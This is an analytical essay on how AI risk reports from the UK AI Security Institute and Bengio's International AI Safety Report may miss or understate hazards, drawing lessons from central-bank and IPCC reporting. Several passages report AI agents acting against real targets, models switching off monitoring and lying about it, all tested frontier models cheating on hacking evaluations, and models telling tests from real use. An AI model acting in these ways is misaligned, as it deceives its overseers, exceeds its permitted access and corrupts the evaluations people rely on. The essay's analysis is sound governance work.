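Bengio and colleagues gave more warning of this than AISI did. They said that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent fails, and that agents might collude, although there was little evidence of collusion yet. They also described experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated monitoring and then lied about it. But they wrote that no AI system was known to have carried out a complete real-world cyberattack on its own. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months later.

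The reports' main judgement has held up so far. They defined loss of control as a situation where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and judged that current systems could not cause it. AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of the first alert, though the unauthorised activity had been going on for about three days by then. The reports therefore gave more attention to the most extreme version of the hazard than to a milder version that was about to happen.

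AISI was also slow to respond. Its staff had decided to allow open internet access when models were weaker, and acknowledged that they had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. Yet in May AISI had told the public that models' hacking skills were improving faster than expected. The Federal Reserve had a similar problem with Silicon Valley Bank, where it had both the information and the power to act.

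News of these incidents also took time to reach outsiders. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Experts writing a report from public sources in August would have missed it.

### Biology

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put biology and chemistry first among five headline results in the summary of its December 2025 report. It wrote that models had "far surpassed PhD-level expertise" in both subjects. On open-ended biology questions, experts with doctorates scored about 38%, and the best models did up to 60% better, or roughly 61%. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, experts scored 44% and the best models about 83%.

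The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had some evidence that models could help people. In one experiment, non-experts who used AI to write instructions for a laboratory procedure had 4.7 times higher odds of producing workable instructions than people who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean that about 54% of the AI group did. In other internal studies, novices with access to a model completed difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI took this as evidence of meaningful real-world help. But it didn't give the success rate of novices without a model, and the most determined novices may have used the model more and succeeded because of their determination.

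In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed a core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence of no benefit than it first appears, because the percentages correspond to only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. For the difference to be statistically significant, the AI group would have needed roughly 14 finishers, almost three times as many as the internet group. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran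 from about 0.7 to 2.6 times, so a trial this size can rule out a very large benefit but not a moderate one.

The trial doesn't show that the biology warnings were a false alarm. Hong and colleagues measured whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, which is only one of several things an attacker would need. They tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable.

Companies also responded to the danger by adding safeguards to several of the models they released in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute got around these safeguards in every system it tested, but the time an expert needed to do so rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. Nobody knows whether the safeguards stopped anyone, so the absence of an attack can't show that the warnings were wrong.

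The trial suggests that AISI overstated how useful the models of that time were to novices. Unlike the central banks before 2008, AISI led with the alarming news, which was the test scores, and then acknowledged that knowledge alone was not enough to match the help a trained researcher gives in a laboratory. A reader who read only the headline message would have overestimated the risk from novices in late 2025.

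Bengio and colleagues described the evidence on biology better, even though they had no tests of their own. They reported that one recent study had found substantial help from AI, while earlier studies, which used small samples and models that were soon out of date, had found little or none. They also noted that experts disagreed about how far the need for equipment, materials and practical skill would still hold back a novice.

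### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects payments, passwords and private messages with mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, a version of a widely used cryptographic method. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one weakness lets an attacker get around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking many keys at once. Keys of this length are outdated, but some old systems still use them.

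OpenAI and Anthropic had also found weaknesses and told the American government about them. In December the two companies said in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the details.

Neither the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) nor Bengio and colleagues had anticipated this. AISI mentioned cryptography only as part of its hacking tests, which included bypassing the cryptographic checks in a piece of software. An attacker can often do that by exploiting a programming mistake, even if the mathematics has no weakness.

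Bengio and colleagues gave code-breaking as an example of something AI could not do, because it lacked precise numerical reasoning. They also reported that most experts thought AI could not solve mathematical problems that require novel insight. Both statements may have been accurate in early 2026, but the first weaknesses became public about nine months later. A bank deciding that spring whether to replace its old encryption keys within the year would have found no reason in the report to hurry.

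## Which AI hazards are such reports likely to miss or play down?

The AI risk reports left out the weaknesses in encryption. When Bengio and colleagues were writing, probably nobody had found them. By December 2026 a few people at AI companies and in the American government knew the details but kept them secret. Reports also miss other hazards because their writers don't know about them, or because somebody who does know cannot or will not describe them.

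### Which hazards the authors can observe

The table sorts AI hazards from the most to the least visible.

| Hazard | Who can observe it | What the authors of a report have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities that evaluators test regularly, such as hacking | AISI, companies, other testers | Scores over several years |
| Harms from wide use, such as fraud | Victims, police, doctors, companies with usage records | Documented cases but few totals |
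| Failures that involve many agents, or many firms using one model | Nobody observes the whole system | Theory and small experiments |
| Abilities of unreleased models | The developer's staff and testers it invites | Whatever the developer discloses |

AISI has run similar hacking tests on one model after another. Its staff underestimated the pace of progress, but they could measure it and noticed when it increased.

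Harms from wide use are harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Tests before release can't fill this gap, because they can miss harms that are rare for each user but still affect many people. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. If one in 10,000 were seriously harmed, that would be at least 70,000 people, but a trial with 1,000 participants would have about a 90% chance of finding no case. Causes are also hard to establish. Some users of AI companion apps have become lonelier, but lonely people may be more likely to use such apps.

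Evaluators usually test one model at a time, which tells them little about what happens when many agents interact or thousands of firms depend on the same model. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a few models now underlie applications in health care, finance and education, so a single fault could appear in all of them at once. Even models from different companies seem to process information in similar ways. Regulators made a comparable mistake before 2008 when they examined banks one by one and found each sound. For AI this is still mostly an analogy, although in AISI's July incident some agents used what earlier agents had left behind.

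Only the developer of an unreleased model can examine it, unless the developer gives others access. People writing a public report therefore don't know how much more capable the best existing model is than the best one they can read about.

Other hazards are missing because the writers decided not to cover them. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticised the first International AI Safety Report for listing risks without explaining how complete the list was or how the writers had chosen it. He also thought the writers relied too much on technical fixes to models. In his field, system safety, engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system of software, people and organisations. For example, a model that sometimes suggests the wrong dose of a drug may do no harm in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription, but may kill someone in a hospital that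 has stopped checking, and tests of the model alone could not reveal this difference.

Bengio narrowed the second edition because he thought an independent review is most useful where the evidence is most uncertain, and because he expected the UN panel to cover the wider effects of AI. Dobbe informally reviewed that edition, so the team had access to his objections. The narrower scope carries the same risk that Sweden's Riksbank ran into with its narrow definition of stability, but it is too early to know whether it will cause the report to miss a hazard.

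### How test results mislead

Even when evaluators test an ability regularly, the score depends on choices that few readers notice. One is the limit on how much work a model may do, often set in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, gives results for the same hacking tests at different limits. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably do tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million, they could do tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model with fewer than 30 million tokens succeeded.

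The limit also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. AISI had measured its doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower one. If the same correction applies to that figure, which is a rough assumption because the periods differ, the length of tasks was doubling about every three months and would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

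Risk reports can understate what a well-funded attacker could do with AI if they rely on tests that limit how many tokens a model can use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which such an attacker could exceed. AISI staff explained in March 2026 that a larger budget had rarely changed results until recently, because older models soon got stuck. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so tests with a fixed limit increasingly underestimate what they can do. AISI has started testing models at several limits. Higher limits don't always change the results, and on one health-care test every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The Bank of England made an error similar to testing with too low a limit in 2018, when it tested pension funds against a rise in interest rates that turned out to be too small.

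Cheating can push scores the other way. In AISI's hacking tests, a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, and rules define what it may attack. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), staff used another AI model to search the records of these tests for forbidden actions. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had told the models to cheat. Some looked for solutions online, while others attacked computers outside the task or probed the test software for the answer.

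A model that cheats on a hacking test seems better at hacking than it is. AISI's staff therefore read the test records by hand before publishing a score, which adds to the reporting lag. To the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated their published results, but they acknowledged that cheating had affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the models about their conduct can't replace these checks, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

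Cheating is also a hazard itself. In one test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test system. AISI published this on 21 July, and a week later its security team detected the much more serious incident in which agents acted against real targets.

Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release could miss a dangerous ability. They also described an "evaluation gap", in which test scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice because real work is messier than a test. AISI's biology results may be an example of this gap. A minister can't correct a test score by adding a standard safety margin, because token limits lower scores and cheating raises them.

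### No past crises to learn from

Many countries have had banking crises, so economists at the BIS could choose thresholds that would have caught two thirds of past ones. AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale, so nobody can check whether a given test score would have come before one, or how many false alarms it would have produced. A company that sets a danger threshold is therefore relying on judgement.

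The absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the public has used such systems for about four years. If the chance of a disaster had been 50% in each of those years, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance of seeing none. If it had been 10% a year, the chance of seeing none would have been about two in three. Four years without a disaster are therefore evidence against a very high risk, but hardly any evidence against a risk of 10% a year. New models also change the risk, so the past four years are a poor guide to the next one. People who think the risk is high have just as short a record to go on.

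Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. More incident reports would help, but few companies have had to file any, which also makes it hard to judge how well existing safeguards work.

### Companies that grant access and governments that want growth

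Companies control much of what outside testers can examine, which has already limited what AISI could learn. When its staff checked whether models' written reasoning revealed their cheating, they had to leave out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because they lacked full access to either model's reasoning.

It is less clear that dependence on companies makes AISI's wording milder. Its staff have a motive to soften it, since an offended company could refuse access to its next model, and the IMF's economists softened their drafts for similar reasons. But although AISI describes its model security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, its web posts include embarrassing results about named models from both, which is evidence against this bias. The Trends Report is harder to judge because it combines results, so no single company is criticized.

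Nobody knows yet how Anthropic and OpenAI will use their rights to remove or postpone material, because the arrangements that let evaluators work inside the companies are only weeks old. For now, the concern about redaction and delay is based on the IMF's experience.

The governments behind these reports also want the AI industry to grow. In a foreword to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the shared assessment would "build trust, enable adoption" and help AI to bring prosperity. An assessment that frightened people might reduce trust and slow adoption. Ireland's central bank seems to have been in a similar position when it avoided alarming statements about house prices for fear of preventing a soft landing.

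There is no comparable evidence that a minister has softened a finding about AI. The International AI Safety Report was written by people who had full control of its content, and AISI opened its Trends Report with its most alarming test scores. A government can also decline to back a report rather than soften it, as the United States did with the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

### Cautious panels

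Expert panels may play down dangers even when nobody pressures them. The best evidence comes from climate science. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues examined the charge that climate scientists exaggerate. They gathered earlier comparisons of real events with the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that regularly reviews climate research. They interviewed scientists who had worked on such assessments.

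Most of the errors found in the IPCC's climate projections were underestimates. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 a year. Summer ice in the Arctic shrank faster than in any of the models the IPCC used in 2007. A few errors were overestimates, mainly in the IPCC's first report, which projected too much warming.

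Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and so ask for stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. A desire to avoid mistakes would not explain the pattern, because it would produce overestimates as well as underestimates.

False alarms can also make scientists reluctant to issue warnings. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of a chemical that destroys ozone, but the late winter was unusually warm and the hole did not appear. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said that it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole formed in 2011.

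The IPCC's 2007 report is the closest parallel with finance. The IPCC knew that its models could not predict how fast the ice sheets of Antarctica and Greenland might slide into the sea, so it left out any future speeding up, apart from a small adjustment, and projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The report stated the omission, but readers tend to remember the range better than the caveat. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Leaving out an effect because it is hard to calculate gives the same total as assuming it is zero. The Bank of England had made the same choice in 2006, when it could not calculate what would happen in markets where nobody would buy.

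Brysse and colleagues relied on only a few comparisons that other people had already made, and one of the four researchers, Michael Oppenheimer, had previously criticised the IPCC's decision on ice sheets in public. A later check was more favourable to the IPCC. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC projected in 1996 that the sea would rise by almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and it rose by 9. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so its total was close partly because other errors offset that one.

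The AI panels have mostly underestimated the speed of progress too, but this doesn't show that caution was the reason. The explanation that panels avoid drama is an analogy from climate science, and much of the AI panels' error came from the age of their evidence. The International AI Safety Report also depends less on agreement than the IPCC's assessments do, since its writers can overrule reviewers. In the first edition, Bengio and the other contributors said they disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

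### The secret weaknesses in encryption

Secrecy is the only kind of omission with a clear example in AI so far. In July 2026, however, AI companies were still openly describing security weaknesses found with their models. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used a model to find an attack on HAWK, a new method for signing digital messages, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to hide them.

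The later findings concerned some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted the American government closely about what to disclose and when, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

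The week before that announcement was confusing. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that on Monday Anthropic described a different, theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's communications, called for organisations to replace their encryption faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. By Saturday an American official was telling people they didn't need to hoard food.

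The announcement gave organisations useful early warning that they should move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that rely on different mathematics. But it did not reveal which of their present methods were weak or how much easier an attack had become. The best clue to the size of the hazard was the companies' own schedule. They had planned to finish replacing their own encryption several years from now, but they moved the deadline to the first half of 2027, and earlier still for critical systems, even though the problem is not an immediate threat.

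The secrecy was probably right, because a detailed account would have helped attackers and nobody needs the details to follow the advice. The trade-off is harder in finance, where a central bank that names a weak bank may cause the run it fears. But secrecy has drawbacks here too. Outsiders can't check the reassuring part of the statement, and without the dates of discovery they can't work out how long the hazard went unreported. Unless a government briefs them, whoever writes the next AI risk reports will know no more than anyone else who read the announcement.

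The episode also gives some direct evidence that a government can have both commercial and security aims. Jay Clayton, the American director of national intelligence, said on the same Saturday that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". The officials who decide how to word such a warning therefore also want American AI companies to succeed, and they had just seen markets react badly to this one. Their reassurance may still be true, but they had a reason to give it that is unrelated to how weak the encryption is.

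### Do the authors exaggerate?

Some critics think AI risk reports are more likely to exaggerate hazards than to play them down. People whose jobs and grants depend on a danger have a reason to find it, and a government institute for AI security would be hard to fund if AI turned out to be safe. Opponents of climate science made the same accusation, and Brysse and colleagues found little to support it in that field. But climate scientists could compare their projections with decades of measurements, which AI researchers can't do.

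There is some evidence that AI hazards have been overstated. AISI exaggerated how much models helped novices in the laboratory. Tests for scheming, in which researchers look for signs that a model secretly works against its users, have also been weak. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI concluded in a July 2025 report that many of these tests "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and have no control condition for comparison. When researchers tell a model to reach a goal "at all costs" and it switches off its monitoring, they learn that it can do this under pressure, but not how often it would in normal use.

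AISI itself published this criticism, even though it has an interest in showing that models are dangerous, which it would not have done if it wanted only to frighten its funders. The cheating study a year later also answered part of the criticism, because nobody had told those models to break the rules and staff could count how often they tried. So there is direct evidence that particular claims were too strong, but none that the need for funding was the cause.

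The best-known sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for their joint essay, Narayanan expects AI to transform society over decades. On catastrophic risks, he thinks there is work to do "but we're on track", and he recommends making society more resilient and helping useful AI to spread. In the essay, they call a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and argue that it should not drive policy.

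In Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Kapoor complained of a "drastic shift" from evidence towards speculation about human extinction. But he also said that a government that openly rejects safety would encourage companies to take more risks. Kapoor helped write both editions of the report that his and Narayanan's argument might seem to be aimed at, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to the second. The IMF did not involve critics in this way before 2008, when people who disagreed mostly sent in comments near the end of the process.

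Sceptics may still be under-represented. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that criticism of the focus on extinction gets a good deal of media coverage but much less academic attention. Writers who review published research will therefore find more work by people who take the danger seriously. Some sceptics in the media have interests of their own. The paper cites Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who said that present problems deserve full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Meta was building frontier models and stood to gain from lighter regulation.

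The most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of very fast AI progress. It denies that speculative risks can be treated as a separate, low-priority category, and argues that governments should not wait until risks are immediate to prepare for them. *AI is not normal technology*, by another critic, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that some of their predictions about AI's limits in forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Bengio answers in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns were only theoretical until the year before the second edition, when researchers began to see early signs of deception and cheating.

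Narayanan and Kapoor are right that authors should separate what they have measured from what they suspect, and the scheming tests show what happens when they don't. But "speculative" is a poor reason to leave a hazard out of a report meant to give early warning, because the warning has to come before the harm. In February 2026 it would have been speculative to write that AI might soon find flaws in the mathematics that protects the internet, but ten months later the NSA was telling organisations to replace their encryption.

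## How should a recurring AI risk report be built?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks often saw a weakness but misjudged its size, chose the wrong headline message or left the response to somebody else. Good rules can make those mistakes less likely, and some central banks have tried such rules since the crisis.

### Severity, likelihood and the headline

A recurring AI risk report should state how likely each hazard is separately from how bad it would be if it happened. Suppose one kind of AI failure has a 30% chance of happening in a given year and would cost £1 billion, and another has a 1% chance and would cost £30 billion. Each has an expected cost of £300 million a year, so a single score based on expected cost would rank them equally. But a government can treat the frequent failure as a running expense, while the rare one calls for a plan to keep hospitals and banks open.

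The Bank of England's staff did this in 2006, but in a box on page 49. The first report from America's Financial Stability Oversight Council, in 2011, was more than 160 pages long, but according to Čihák and colleagues, some readers still wanted to know how severe each risk was. Comelli and Ogawa found that central banks often use a risk matrix when they can't put numbers on a weakness. This is usually a grid with likelihood on one side and harm on the other. It rates the two separately, but "high impact" could mean £1 billion or £100 billion.

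Four years without an AI disaster provide little evidence about how likely one is, but its severity depends partly on things people can count, such as how many hospitals rely on the same software. Authors who can't estimate the likelihood should write "unknown" and leave the severity estimate unchanged. That estimate still depends on the chosen scenario, so authors should also state how large a shock the system could survive, as the Bank could have done for pension funds in 2018.

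A recurring AI risk report should put its overall conclusion last. In May 2026, Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, began the summary of *Financial stability and preparedness* (2026) by calling the Swedish financial system stable. Two sentences later, it said AI could make risks more complex and harder to assess. Both statements may well be true, but a bank director who read only the first would have learned nothing about AI. About a month later, European regulators rated the cyber risk to the financial system "severe".

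A better rule is to list the hazards first and write the headline from that list. The headline then names the most severe hazard, its likelihood, and the hazard that has worsened most since the last edition. Good news about banks' capital or companies' safeguards can follow. The drawback is that some hazard is always the worst one, so the first sentence will be alarming every year and readers will stop noticing it. Reporting the change helps, because in some years the headline will be that no hazard has got worse.

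If AISI's staff had been required to open their December 2025 report with a statement about harm instead of test scores, they would have had to confront how limited the evidence on novices in the laboratory was.

### The same measures, and last year's mistakes

Čihák and colleagues examined the reports of eight central banks from 2008 to 2011. Only South Africa and Latvia published a standard table of bank ratios. The others mostly used charts, and their choice of ratios tended to change from year to year. An author who chooses the measures afresh for each report can drop one that has started to look bad, perhaps without noticing, and readers can't easily tell.

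A fixed set of measures would be harder to keep in AI risk reports than in central banks' reports, because models outgrow the tests. Report writers could run the old and new tests on the same models for one edition, much as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a price index. Suppose the best model completes 95 of 100 old tasks and 40 of 100 new ones. If next year's model completes 70 of the new tasks, readers can see progress that the old test would have hidden because only five points were left to gain. AISI could likewise publish its results at both its old token limit and a higher one each time, which would need little beyond extra computing.

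Each edition should also open with the main judgements of the previous one and what happened next. The central banks of Korea, New Zealand and Canada print a diagram or table that compares each risk with its level in the last edition. This shows how the bank's opinion has changed, but not whether the opinion was right.

The Riksbank's staff did review the bank's past warnings, but only years later. In *The Riksbank's work with financial stability* (2018), Johansson, Molin and colleagues wrote that the bank had warned of overheating in the Baltic countries as early as spring 2004, but had at first toned down the danger to Swedish banks. It sharpened its tone only in 2006. This finding is useful, but an AI report would need such a review in less than ten years.

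Probabilities make the check easier. For a forecast with probability p, let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is then

(p − o)²

and lower is better. Take the two forecasts of very fast AI progress, 20% from AI specialists and 8% from skilled general forecasters. If it happens, the specialists score 0.64 and the forecasters 0.85. If it doesn't, the specialists score 0.04 and the forecasters about 0.006. One forecast proves little, but an average over 30 or 40 would show whose judgement to trust.

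Authors who expect their judgements to be scored have a reason to write vaguely, so every main judgement should include a probability and a date. Some of these will be rough guesses, but "about one in five by next December" is more useful to a reader than "possible".

### Gaps and disagreements

Of the eight central banks, Iceland's was the most open about missing data. In 2009 and 2010 it told readers that its figures on bank loans were uncertain and its figures on households were incomplete. Canada's central bank noted in 2008 that life and health insurers disclosed less than banks did. The other six rarely mentioned gaps in their data.

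The Riksbank now goes further and names who could fill a gap. In its *Financial Stability Report 2026:1* (2026), it asked the government and parliament for better data on household debt and a law letting the authorities analyse it. Writers on AI are already fairly open about what they don't know. This gives critics an easy target, but leaving the gaps out would only postpone the criticism. These writers could also say who holds the missing figures and roughly how far those figures might move the estimate. Otherwise readers will treat the unknown part as zero, as they did with the Bank of England's stress test.

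Publishing dissenting views is harder to get right. In *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011), a newsletter, the IMF's evaluators asked for both an environment that encourages dissent and one clear, consistent message. These goals can conflict. When the IMF published both sides of its argument about emerging economies in 2013, an official could pick the reassuring side.

A workable compromise is a single headline with a short box for disagreements that would change what a reader should do. Each dissenter would state a probability and the evidence that would change their mind. The Riksbank's interest-rate setters already disclose more than this. They wrote in *The Executive Board's consultation response* (2016) that their minutes express in full what was said at their meetings. The experts behind the first International AI Safety Report said that they disagreed on several questions, so there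 are disagreements to put in such a box. The danger is that a minister who would rather do nothing will quote only the box.

### Between editions, and behind closed doors

A yearly report suits slow-changing risks such as household debt better than fast-changing ones such as AI hacking skills. Authors could commit to publishing an update whenever a main indicator has doubled since the last edition or update. That would mean two updates between yearly editions if the length of cyber tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, and one if it doubles every eight months. Updates would come more often when the hazard grows faster, and nobody would have to decide when to release bad news. A single odd result could set off a false alarm, so the rule should require two separate tests to show the doubling.

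Bengio's team published its 2025 updates without such a trigger. A rule would probably have shortened the three months AISI took to publish its faster estimate in 2026.

Some findings can't be made public. India's central bank publishes a stability report twice a year, but it also gives its senior management a quarterly risk monitor and tracks the markets every month without publishing the results. An AI report could likewise have a confidential annex for weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

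Regulators could use the annex to hide embarrassing findings. To limit this, the public edition should state how many items the annex contains, which officials received it, and when someone will review each item for release. Secrecy may also keep a message from reaching the people who need it, as the IMF's Early Warning Exercise shows.

### Outside evaluation

Sweden's parliament has had outsiders evaluate the Riksbank in 2006, 2011 and 2016, and again for the decade to 2024. The evaluations mostly concern interest rates, but the 2011 evaluators criticised the Riksbank's analysis of liquidity.

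The Riksbank's board replies in writing to evaluations of its monetary policy. In 2016 it answered the recommendations of the economists Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King one by one, stating where it agreed. It accepted, for instance, that it should publish a post-mortem on why markets had expected a different path for interest rates from the one it forecast, but saw no need to clarify who was responsible for exchange-rate policy. The practice continues, as in the *Consultation response regarding the Evaluation of Sweden's monetary policy 2015–2024* (2026).

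It is hard to prove that evaluation improved the Riksbank's reports. By 2019 its staff were testing how four big banks would cope if funding dried up, and they reported that the banks were sensitive to this, but they would have learned the same lesson from the crisis without any evaluators. At the IMF, evaluators wrote in 2011 that earlier reviews had identified many of the same problems, and that the system for following up their work was still weak. An evaluation therefore needs a written reply and a set date for checking what changed. No publisher of an AI risk report seems to have commissioned an evaluation yet. Parliament or another outside body should choose the evaluators, because an institute that picks its own will be tempted to pick friendly ones.

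### Tying a warning to action

When the Riksbank began its report in 1997, it hoped to influence banks by "moral suasion", or words alone. Since 2010 it has also published recommendations and reviewed what people did about the previous ones. The recommendations are often specific, so readers can check whether they were followed. In November 2011, ForexLive reported, the Riksbank called on the four major banks to hold core capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets from 2013 and 12% from 2015.

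The Riksbank's *Financial Stability Report 2019:2* (2019) has a one-page table showing who each recommendation is for. The Riksbank recommends that the government and parliament reform housing and tax policy, that the supervisor set a minimum ratio of capital to total assets of 5%, and that the banks publish their liquidity ratios at least quarterly. It also criticises the governance of its own payment system, which is a good sign in such a report.

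Repeating a warning has not always led to action. The Riksbank began telling Euroclear Sweden, which settles trades in securities, to modernise its system in 2013, but by 2019 the company had only decided to do so. The board called household debt an urgent problem in 2016 and in 2026 was still asking politicians to limit borrowing relative to income. Follow-up shows parliament how long a warning has gone unanswered, but it doesn't make anyone act on it.

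British law does more. The *Bank of England Act 1998*, as Parliament amended it after the crisis, makes the Bank's Financial Policy Committee responsible for finding threats to the whole system and writing the stability report. The committee can send recommendations to the two main financial regulators. If it invokes the relevant clause, they must act as soon as reasonably practicable or tell the committee how far they haven't and why. The committee can also give binding directions in a few areas, such as mortgage limits. It must explain its reasons, and it can't single out one firm.

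In *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (2024), Bennett, Coppins and colleagues at the Bank of England count 24 recommendations from the committee since 2013, plus 25 from an interim committee in the two years before. In June 2014, for example, the committee recommended that lenders make no more than 15% of new mortgages at 4.5 times the borrower's income or above. One regulator wrote rules to apply this limit, and the other issued guidance. Before Britain left the European Union, the committee also published and regularly updated a checklist of what the government and firms had to do to avoid disruption.

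The duty covers only those two regulators. When the committee wanted safer pension funds after the September 2022 crisis, it had to address the Pensions Regulator, which had no legal obligation to reply. A duty to respond also does little until someone makes a specific recommendation. The committee had existed for years before the crisis without making the one that would have prevented it.

In the United States, the law that created the Financial Stability Oversight Council lists what its yearly report must cover, including emerging threats and recommendations, and requires its chair to present the report to Congress in person. This guarantees legislators a chance to ask why a threat is still there, but they don't have to act. Hedge funds built up their leverage in Treasury trades while the council was reporting every year.

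An AI report could borrow from all three. Its authors would address each recommendation to a named ministry, regulator or company and give it a date. Public bodies would have to comply or publish their reasons within, say, 60 days, and the lead author would appear before a parliamentary committee. Britain lacks an important part of this, because no regulator there has power over frontier models, and a comply-or-explain rule can't make a body use powers it doesn't have. The EU's AI Office has such powers, so the duty to comply or explain would fit most easily there, as an obligation to answer the scientific panel's alerts.

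### One entry, written twice

Here is an invented entry on AI-assisted cyberattacks, in the manner of a 2006 stability report.

> Rapid AI development may make cyberattacks faster and cheaper. Attackers already use AI to find flaws in software, and it is likely to improve further. Defenders also benefit from it, and organisations continue to invest in security. By far the most likely outcome is that attacks will remain manageable. Simultaneous attacks on several essential services are possible but would require an unlikely combination of events. The authorities will continue to monitor developments.

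The next version follows the rules above and uses only AISI test results that were public by early July 2026. The costs, probabilities, hospitals and dissenters are made up to illustrate the format.

> Attackers using AI could close hospitals for weeks, and this danger has grown more than any other since our last edition. In our scenario, one flaw in shared software disables 200 hospitals for 14 days. At £500,000 to £1 million per hospital per day, that would cost £1.4 billion to £2.8 billion, plus harm to patients that we cannot estimate. We put the chance of this within a year at about 1 in 20, with low confidence, and the chance of a marked rise in ordinary attacks at about 3 in 4. The length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, not every eight as we wrote in December. We also estimate that open-weight models are four to eight months behind closed ones, so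 anyone could have a model as good as April's best between August and December. We were wrong to write that models struggled with attacks in many stages. One has now completed both of our simulations, though these were small and undefended. We don't know how many attacks already involve AI. The security firms that investigate breaches have some of these figures, and we have asked them for totals. Two of our nine authors put the hospital scenario at 1 in 100, because attackers still need skilled people to pick targets. A single attack without such people would change their minds. Hospitals should install critical security updates within seven days, starting by 1 October. The health ministry should accept this recommendation or publish its reasons for rejecting it by 1 September. We will issue an update if an open-weight model completes either simulation.

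The older style contains no identifiable false statement, but no hospital manager could use it. The new entry gives the severity separately, so "unlikely" doesn't make the danger seem small, and it shows the multiplication, so a critic can replace £500,000 with a better figure. The opening sentence now comes from the entry's contents. Because the December figures are beside the new ones, a reader can see that the earlier estimate was too slow and may discount this one accordingly. The entry also states the gap, so the ministry knows whom to ask. The dissent includes a lower probability but doesn't weaken the advice, since updating software is sensible at either figure.

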